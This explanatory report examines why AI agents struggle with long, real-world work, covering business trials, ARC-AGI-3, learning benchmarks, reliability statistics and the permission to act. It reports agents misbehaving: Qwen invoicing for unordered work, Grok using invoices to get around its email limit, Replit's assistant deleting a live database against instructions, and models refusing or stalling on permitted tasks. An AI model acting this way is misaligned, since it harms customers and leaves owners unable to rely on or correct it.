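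The scoring explains much of Astra's behaviour. Andon Labs ranked the models by their profit after about three days, and even Claude Fable 5.2, which sold the most, earned back only about 41 cents for each dollar it spent. Anyone expecting such returns would have been right to spend as little as possible. An owner who wants a business to last might still spend money to learn what customers want, but the contest ended before that knowledge could raise profits.

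Scoring rules can reward inaction in ordinary benchmarks too. Rana and Ivanov note that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because the checking program accepts empty responses. A developer who used such a check in training would teach the model to do nothing. Rana and Ivanov confirmed that an idle agent scores zero on all 300 of their own tasks.

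But the sleeping agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial had less to gain from inaction, because the company paid for running the models separately from the money it gave each agent. An agent that stayed awake could have improved its product or website without spending any of its own money. Some waiting may have been reasonable, since customers take time to answer emails, but that hardly justifies sleeping for 40 hours of a three-day trial.

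Caution better explains Astra's requests for help. Gemini 4 Neon was more self-reliant under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain the difference. Training probably explains it, though it could have made Astra less capable at those tasks rather than more careful.

But caution can't explain all idleness. In the same trial as the sleeping agents, Qwen 3.8 sent invoices for work that nobody had ordered. Grok did the same on a smaller scale after reaching its email limit, and noted with approval that invoices got around the limit. Caution also doesn't explain why the CRUX agents stopped early, since another experiment would have harmed nobody. Stopping early didn't help their scores, which depended only on the quality of the paper. Kirgis and colleagues had also encouraged them to use the rest of their budgets.

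That leaves a lack of ability as the best explanation for the CRUX agents' behavior. They still had ideas, since the reports they submitted at the first deadline listed what they would do with more time. But one of them had stopped with three and a half hours left, and both had most of their money left. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that the agents didn't grasp what their limits meant in practice. When given a 24-hour extension, the agent working on personas tried one more method in a nine-hour test, which failed, and then stopped for good.

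Agents can be much more persistent when the next step is obvious, as the best models showed in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. A vending machine regularly needs refilling, and each sale shows that the work was worthwhile. In a new business with no customers, an agent has to decide what is worth doing and may get no sign for days that it chose well. Much of what looks like a lack of initiative may therefore be the same weakness in judgement that METR found when it asked models to design evaluations.

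Andon Labs could distinguish between the three explanations by repeating its contest under different rules. It could give each model $1,000 to spend but not keep, and rank the models by revenue, so that doing nothing would no longer win. If Astra then advertised and made sales, the old scoring rule would explain its earlier inaction. If it still asked for help with every form, its training would be the more likely cause. If it spent the whole $1,000 and found no customers, the problem would be its ability.

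## Coping with unfamiliar situations and learning from experience

Programs like AlphaZero are good at games, but each plays only the games it has practised. The general-purpose language models that now run shops and write software have often done badly at unfamiliar games, including puzzles that a person with no training can solve in minutes. A new shop is unfamiliar too, so the same weakness could help explain why agents struggle in business. But the weakness may be disappearing, since the best score on one test of unfamiliar games rose from under 1% to 100% between March and November 2026.

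### Why mastery of one game doesn't carry over

Togelius and his colleagues argued in 2026 that AI wins at games using methods that break down when the game changes. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* sets out their reasons. Reinforcement learning fits an agent to the situations it met in training, so just moving or recolouring objects on the screen can make it useless. For instance, an agent might learn to steer the red shape, or to steer whichever shape responds to the keys. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the more general one. An agent that learned to steer the red shape will then fail if a designer makes the character blue.

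Search depends less on past practice, because a program can look ahead in any game whose next position it can compute. But search needs a fast and accurate simulator, and most modern video games run far too slowly to serve as one.

Language models have learned from text about thousands of games, not from long sequences of situations and moves. When they finish a well-known game, they often rely on a scaffold built for that game. Togelius and colleagues think models do better at programming because it resembles a game with clear rules and quick feedback, and because models have had an enormous amount of practice at it.

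*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Togelius co-wrote, introduced a benchmark of arcade-style games for language models. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said of the models, "They absolutely suck. All of them." According to Popular Science, a curiosity-driven agent may need four million key presses, or 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even new kinds of game in under ten hours. Togelius and colleagues propose a much harder test, in which one system would have to win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store with no more practice than a person needs.

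The claim that a language model facing a new game is almost certain to fail was already too strong by July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Sol also won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its training data ended. The Slay the Spire 2 result is better evidence about new games, although the sequel shares a lot with the original.

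Language models can also make search more flexible. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) had a model translate a game into code, which a conventional search program then used to look ahead. In nine of ten games, four of them invented for the study, this method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly. It needs no ready-made simulator, but it works only where a model can capture the rules in code.

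### Puzzles without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of 135 small games. The foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, set up its own studio to design games unlike any existing ones. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Nobody explains the controls or the aim, and an AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

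The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each level it completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, from people who had never seen the game:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

An agent that beats the baseline gets a limited bonus. Later levels count for more, because a player can sometimes get through the first by luck. In this invented example, an agent completes three of a game's five levels:

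| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets 2.25 points out of 15, or 15%. If it had finished every level in twice the human number of actions, it would have scored 25%.

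When ARC Prize released the test in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of four leading models, with 0.50%. An agent could earn that score by completing the first level of about one game in 13 at a human pace and completing nothing else. ARC Prize says people "can solve 100% of the environments" because ten members of the public tried each game, and it kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

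In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the models usually identified what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus worked out that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but not that it should turn the container and then pour to copy a pattern. The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves testing rules from those games. In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then relied on the same misunderstanding in the second level, where it no longer worked.

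### From under 1% to 100%

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results for both set-ups in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

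The standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model, lets the model see its past moves and brief notes but discards the private reasoning behind each move. It also drops the oldest messages once the record passes 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 pictures of the game at 4,096 cells each. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move, without its earlier plans and eventually without its earlier observations.

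OpenAI then tried two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises the record when it gets too long. With these settings, Sol's score on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The adapted set-up in the table works the same way.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special scaffolds. When it hired researchers to build scaffolds for a few public games, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings open to every customer but rules out scaffolds containing knowledge of the test. OpenAI's two settings meet that standard.

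Both the set-up and a much better model contributed to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the set-up, but scores in the standard set-up also rose, from 7.8% for Sol in July to 62.7% for Astra in early September.

Other results suggest that limited memory was Astra's main weakness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before answering. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up. In the adapted set-up, where Astra could keep its earlier conclusions, extra thinking hardly helped, and the scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%.

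Astra's results also contradicted one of ARC Prize's predictions, that AI would need many more actions than people even in games it could solve. In the adapted set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But it cost roughly $315 per game, compared with $13 to $18 for a human tester.

The scoring may make the models' improvement look more sudden than it was. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A model that almost understands the game may get stuck early and score close to zero, so a modest improvement in understanding can greatly raise its score. A score near zero on such a test is therefore weak evidence that success is years away.

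Practice on similar games could also have contributed. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the numbering wasn't mentioned in the prompt. For the new test, ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones, which rules out simple memorisation, but a company could still generate thousands of new games for training.

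Systems built for the test can do well without being generally capable. A reinforcement learning system led a 2025 preview with a score of 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The company Tufa Labs won this year's contest for open-source systems that run offline with a score of 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

These games also lack much of what makes running a shop difficult. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a definite end, and many mistakes can be undone with one key. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a genuine advance but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems and still misjudge what a user wanted, which is a serious fault in a shop manager but can't show up in a puzzle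 with no user.

### Thirty rounds of the same board game

Most ARC-AGI-3 games can be solved in a few minutes. A job also requires learning over weeks, so that one attempt improves the next. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench to test this. Models play 10 or 30 rounds in a row of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. They have the rulebook, a list of cards and a map, and Epoch encourages them to take notes. Only the last fifth of the rounds count, so a model has 24 rounds to experiment in the longer version.

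GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear improvement over 30 rounds. All three stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an experienced human player achieved.

Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per turn, which allowed 15 turns a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per turn and had fewer than eight turns a day, compared with about five for random play. They rushed towards objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that were damaging them. They also experimented very little. The game has 32 basic types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice rounds.

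Epoch had only one experienced player for comparison, so the test doesn't yet show how quickly people improve. The models tested are also out of date. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which GPT-6 Astra almost completed in September. The July results are therefore a poor guide to how the newest models would do at Earthborne Rangers, but they do show that a model can play a game reasonably well and still fail to learn from 24 practice rounds.

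### Unfamiliar software and toy blocks

Professional software is closer to ordinary work than games are. In *Running the Gauntlet*, Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on GauntletBench, a set of 100 tasks in five programs that other benchmarks rarely cover, including a video editor, a 3D modeller and a circuit designer. In June, the best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people with no expertise completed more than 80%. The tasks also depend heavily on vision, for example to follow movement or judge shapes in three dimensions, so some of the failures may come from poor vision rather than unfamiliarity. Testing agents on equally visual tasks in familiar software would help separate the two causes.

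In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach look more closely at how agents respond to failure. In their benchmark, BuilderBench, a model directs a simulated robot arm to build structures from cubes. It gets three attempts and writes itself a summary of what it has learned as it goes.

One structure is a T, with two cubes side by side on top of a single cube. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies exactly above an edge of the lower one, and the slightest nudge tips it off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach 2.8 centimetres from its centre, while the upper cubes are centred only 2 centimetres out. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly noted that the overlap was marginal, but it planned to put the cube back in almost the same place and never tried turning the lower one.

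In another task, two stacked cubes have to stay in mid-air. The robot can do this by holding both at once. Opus guessed that there was an invisible platform, although cubes had already fallen to the ground there in its first attempt.

Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the agents nearly always took the action they expected to solve the task immediately, and hardly ever acted just to learn something. The models in EBR-bench had the same problem when they kept returning to one deck. BuilderBench's published results come from models available in March 2026, before the large gain on ARC-AGI-3. Three attempts also give agents little chance to experiment.

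### Why a model forgets on the job

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience gained on the job, after training. Language models in ordinary use don't have it. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which then stay fixed while customers use the model. An agent that has run a shop for six months has the same parameters as on its first day, unless the owner has replaced the model.

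Companies have practical reasons not to keep training a network on its experience after release. One network serves a huge number of customers, and a lesson from one shop may be wrong for the next. Training a network on new material can also make it worse at what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

An agent built on a language model has to keep its experience as text in a context window of limited size. In *Language and Experience* (2025), a language model wrote out a plan at every step of an unfamiliar game. Those plans soon filled its window, so it couldn't carry information across many rounds. More rounds might not have helped, because the model also had trouble inferring the rules. A network trained by reinforcement learning could store its experience in its weights, but even after 2,000 rounds per game it had solved no levels in several games, because it never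 came across a reward.

Notes in a file can outlast the context window, but the agent has to record the right things and look them up at the right time. Luna failed to do this with its lateness policy.

### Better notes and adjustable weights

Notes are the simplest remedy, and their value depends heavily on the model that writes them. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for each ARC-AGI-3 game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When its scaffold let it run programs, it wrote small tools for particular games and checked their predictions against what happened. Such programs make good notes because the agent can test them. In BuilderBench, by contrast, Opus blamed one failure on an inaccurate grip and recorded this as a lesson without ever checking it.

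To test whether the models struggled to write good notes or to use them, Epoch gave them a strategy guide from an experienced player. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, which suggested that the models had trouble using even good advice. Scores rose more when Epoch later wrote a guide with more specific step-by-step instructions. An agent may therefore benefit more from past experience if its owner gives it a detailed procedure rather than general advice.

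Another remedy is to update the weights during use. In test-time training, a system receives a puzzle with a few solved examples, trains briefly on material derived from them, and then answers. This method reached 53.5% on the first ARC-AGI test in 2024. In 2025, a team from NVIDIA combined it with artificially generated puzzles and won the contest on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with 24%. ARC Prize also gave awards that year to two related systems, SOAR and CompressARC. SOAR trains a language model on records of its own attempts and reached 52% on the first test. CompressARC has no prior training, learns only from the puzzle it is solving, and scored 20% to 34%.

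The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose to 91.25% in 2026, and Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. This is rapid progress at adapting to individual puzzles, but each puzzle comes with solved examples that show what a correct answer looks like. A shop's records show only what happened under the decisions its manager made. An agent that updated its weights from those records could learn the wrong lesson, which would be harder to find and delete than a mistaken line in a file.

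### Abilities that leave little trace in the data

Some researchers think better memory won't be enough, because the training data never showed models how people learn. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) that these data mostly record what people produced, not the thinking behind it. A finished report doesn't show when its writer noticed a mistake, dropped a bad plan or judged a question too hard. They list several abilities that therefore leave little trace in the data, including monitoring one's own work, switching strategy, lifelong learning and understanding other people.

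Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 for a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote sophisticated code for the board, but the puzzles were usually invalid. When the researchers told Claude Code about its failures, it kept composing positions the same way instead of checking them with a chess library it had already loaded. Mineault and colleagues propose training models on records of people's spoken thoughts, eye movements and brain activity. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of brain recordings as a first milestone before anyone funds more.

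Claims that AI lacks some human ability have often gone out of date quickly, including one in this paper. Its August version cites the ARC-AGI tests as evidence that people quickly work out unknown rules while models struggle. A month later, GPT-6 Astra was learning the rules of new games in fewer actions than most people. Mineault and colleagues expected some of this. They warn that newer models may no longer fail their chess example, and accept that ordinary AI research may remove such weaknesses before brain data can help.

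Astra's success undermines their example more than their theory, which holds that AI improves fastest where researchers have good data and clear measures. ARC-AGI-3 gave companies a clear measure of how well AI learns unknown rules. No equally prominent test yet measures whether an agent gets better at a job over several months. Togelius's proposed contest of 100 commercial games would come closer than another set of short puzzles, because a player would have to keep improving at each game for tens of hours.

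## Reliability, irreversible errors and permission to act

A job that lasts for months gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%. The weaker agent gets through ten steps 90% of the time, so someone who watched it for only ten steps would probably see nothing wrong.

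### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used this reasoning to explain why agents succeed less often at METR's longer tasks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its probability of completing a task of length *t* is

*P* = exp(−0.693 · *t* / *h*)

The constant 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, so *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

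The formula also gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of 35 minutes or less.

METR's measurements allow a check on the first of these ratios. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives the figures for GPT-5.

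| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |
| Constant failure rate | – | – | 0.32 |

All three ratios are below the prediction. A constant failure rate would give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but its measured horizon was shorter, so it failed at short tasks more often than a constant rate implies. The figures for Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from February 2026. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting and put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a range wide enough that the true ratio could be close to GPT-5's.

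In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which replaces *t* / *h* in the formula with (*t* / *h*)ᵏ. The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton found a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Compared with a constant rate, a *k* below 1 means more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones.

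Both curves, and the one METR itself uses, can describe an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |
| METR's curve, *b* = 0.6 | 8 hours | 12 minutes | 23% |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull, but not by enough to show which is right, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would make the result unreliable. An employer who needs 99% reliability therefore can't tell from a published horizon which tasks an agent is ready for.

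METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. If horizons continue to double every 3.6 months and the 99% horizon grows at that rate too, it will reach any given length two to three years after the 50% horizon does, depending on the curve.

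### Do agents really fail less as they go on?

A falling failure rate may mean that agents settle into a task, or only that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The average risk of failure therefore falls from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, although no task becomes safer as the agent works on it.

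*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that horizon curves can't distinguish these explanations, or even rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated runs help, because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome if tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs of a task were independent.

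Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two openly available models, the models were less accurate on the steps that both versions shared when they were asked for twice as many steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. The steps were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work, but the result is evidence against treating a week's work as a series of independent hours.

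### Noticing and repairing errors

Most real mistakes don't ruin a job if somebody catches them. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective error rate drops to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. It could also complete a task ten times as long with the original 37% probability. Repairing more errors can therefore extend the length of task an agent can complete as much as making fewer errors.

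To repair an error, an agent needs some sign that it has made one. The agents that wrote a compiler could find errors by running test programs, but when an agent runs a shop, customers may stop coming without saying why. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, note that errors can compound when an agent bases later decisions on a false picture of its situation. For example, Fable 5's drone software relied on a faulty map and flew the drone into a wall.

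METR's staff saw agents getting better at correcting their mistakes as early as 2025. They read transcripts of failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to look for information themselves.

In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also points out that a mixture of strong and weak workers would produce the same pattern.

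Errors in some steps can't be repaired. If five of the 100 steps are irreversible, such as payments or deletions, and the agent repairs nine out of ten errors in the other 95, it succeeds 86% of the time. Those five steps cause about a third of the remaining failures. A person who checked only those five steps and caught every error in them would raise the success rate to 91%.

### The same task three times

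*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents vary from one attempt to the next. Its 100 everyday tasks are based on patterns in more than ten million requests to personal assistants. A typical task came with nearly 200 files, some outdated or contradictory. The researchers ran 19 models in up to five scaffolds, at three levels of effort, and gave each combination three attempts at every task, 84,600 in total. To pass, an agent had to meet every requirement for correctness and safety.

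| Result | Average of all models | GPT-6 Astra | Astra if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single attempt passes | 42.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| At least one of three passes | 59.9% | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| All three pass | 26.5% | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra passed all three trials on about half of the tasks and none on a quarter of them. On the remaining quarter it passed one or two of the three, so a user who sees it succeed once can't be sure it will succeed again. Still, Astra is more consistent than a 62.5% pass rate alone would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 was less consistent on METR's longest tasks. According to Cotra, it solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four reliably.

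The pass rates understate how useful the agents were. In one task, an agent had to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that supported its choice. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but 518 of those attempts failed only because they left out a required file. That omission might not matter to someone who just wants a place to eat, but it would matter to a firm that has to justify its decisions.

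About 17% of all attempts failed at least one safety check. So did 11% of the attempts that were otherwise entirely correct, which is more worrying because a user who looked only at the result would have accepted them. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or the release of a payment that included the wrong month's charges. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with safety failures in 4.2% of its correct attempts.

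These percentages don't measure harm. The check that agents failed most often required a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an agent could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues used an AI judge. Human reviewers agreed with only ten of the 17 safety failures they checked, and they rejected three of the 84 safety passes. Passes are far more common than failures, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than 17%.

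The scaffold affects reliability too. Astra passed 65% of attempts with the best scaffold and 55% with the worst. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds, but it ranked only third on average. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also compared models and scaffolds over repeated runs. For one combination on a programming test, the best of four runs beat the average by 19 percentage points. The best run beat the average in all 76 combinations, but this shows little more than that results varied, because the best run can never be worse than the average.

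### When one error outweighs the gains

A shop owner who judges agents by how often they succeed can choose the wrong one. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 orders a month and save $5 on every order they get right. One makes a single mistake, a $10,000 payment to a fraudster. The other makes 50 mistakes that cost $20 each to fix.

| Agent | Success rate | Savings | Cost of errors | Net result |
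|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | $4,995 | $10,000 | −$5,005 |
| B | 95% | $4,750 | $1,000 | $3,750 |

Agent A would need a success rate above 99.95% to be worth using. The owner could get most of the benefit sooner by requiring a person to approve large payments.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures reliability separately from success. It uses four questions borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Does the agent behave the same way each time? Does it still work after small changes, such as a reworded request or a tool that stops responding? Can it predict when it is likely to be wrong? How bad are its failures?

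One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, because its results are predictable and its owner knows not to use it for that task.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety risk by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, on a scale that runs up to 1. An agent that commits one violation of severity 1 in every 100 tasks gets a risk of 0.01, and so does one that commits four violations of severity 0.25. They keep this score out of their overall average because good behaviour in 99% of cases could hide a disaster in the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few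 as catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does during a task as well as the result. In one catastrophic failure in 2025, the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while success rates rose. Results for newer models on ShellBench are more encouraging, with GPT-6 Astra passing every attempt on 65% of the tasks it could solve at least once, compared with an average of 44% for all models. The most capable models can therefore also be the more consistent ones, but even Astra falls far short of the standards of older industries such as aviation, where American regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

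### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of AI acting in public without a person in control, where an error can kill. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. By April 2025, it was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week in four metropolitan areas, and it has since expanded to more.

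At that scale, a success rate of 99.9% per ride would leave 250 failed rides a week. METR tried to apply time horizons to driving in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), but the usual measure is crashes per mile, which also assumes a constant failure rate. In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

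The company did the study itself, but the differences are too large to be explained by modest errors in the estimates for human drivers. The study covered too few miles to compare death rates. American drivers cause roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would have caused fewer than one over the same distance. Researchers needed several times as many miles to make that comparison.

Waymo achieved this partly by limiting its cars to areas it has mapped in detail. In unclear situations, a car's software can request advice from a person working remotely. Waymo also needs official permission to operate the cars, and regulators can withdraw it. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California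 suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

### Ability and permission

Cruise's cars could drive just as well after the suspension as before. AI agents used in business also face limits unrelated to their skill. Websites block visitors that look automated, and banks and landlords need a person or company to sign. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shops for its users, alleging that the agent was disguised as an ordinary browser.

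Liability also gives owners a reason to limit what agents are allowed to do. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about fares for bereaved relatives, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

Developers also add rules about what their models may do. Anthropic's screening made Claude Fable 5 refuse about a third of the tasks in one exam, and GPT-6.2 Astra declined to accept websites' terms of service in Andon Labs' contest. Benchmarks count such refusals as failures, though a model without these rules might have completed the tasks.

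Utah is gradually giving AI permission to act. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

| Patients | Oversight by a physician |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
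| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

These patient numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the AI makes no serious mistakes with 100 patients, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3%, or as high as 0.6% after 500. This schedule would be reckless for chemotherapy, but it is tolerable here because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should be mild and easy to correct.

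### Do institutions set the pace?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the reliability study, offers a general theory of such limits. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. The last two stages depend on people and organisations, and can take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Where mistakes are costly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to start small and expand as they gather evidence, as Waymo and Utah have done. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, takes seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but still expects human and organisational change to set the pace more than AI's capabilities do.

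Critics reply that sufficiently capable systems will get around slow institutions. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people already use AI for serious work without waiting for their institutions to approve. Recent figures support this. Koc and colleagues cite Meta's report that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada set up its Muse assistant within six weeks, and that users frequently connected their email and calendars. An AI company can also use a new model for its own research without outside permission.

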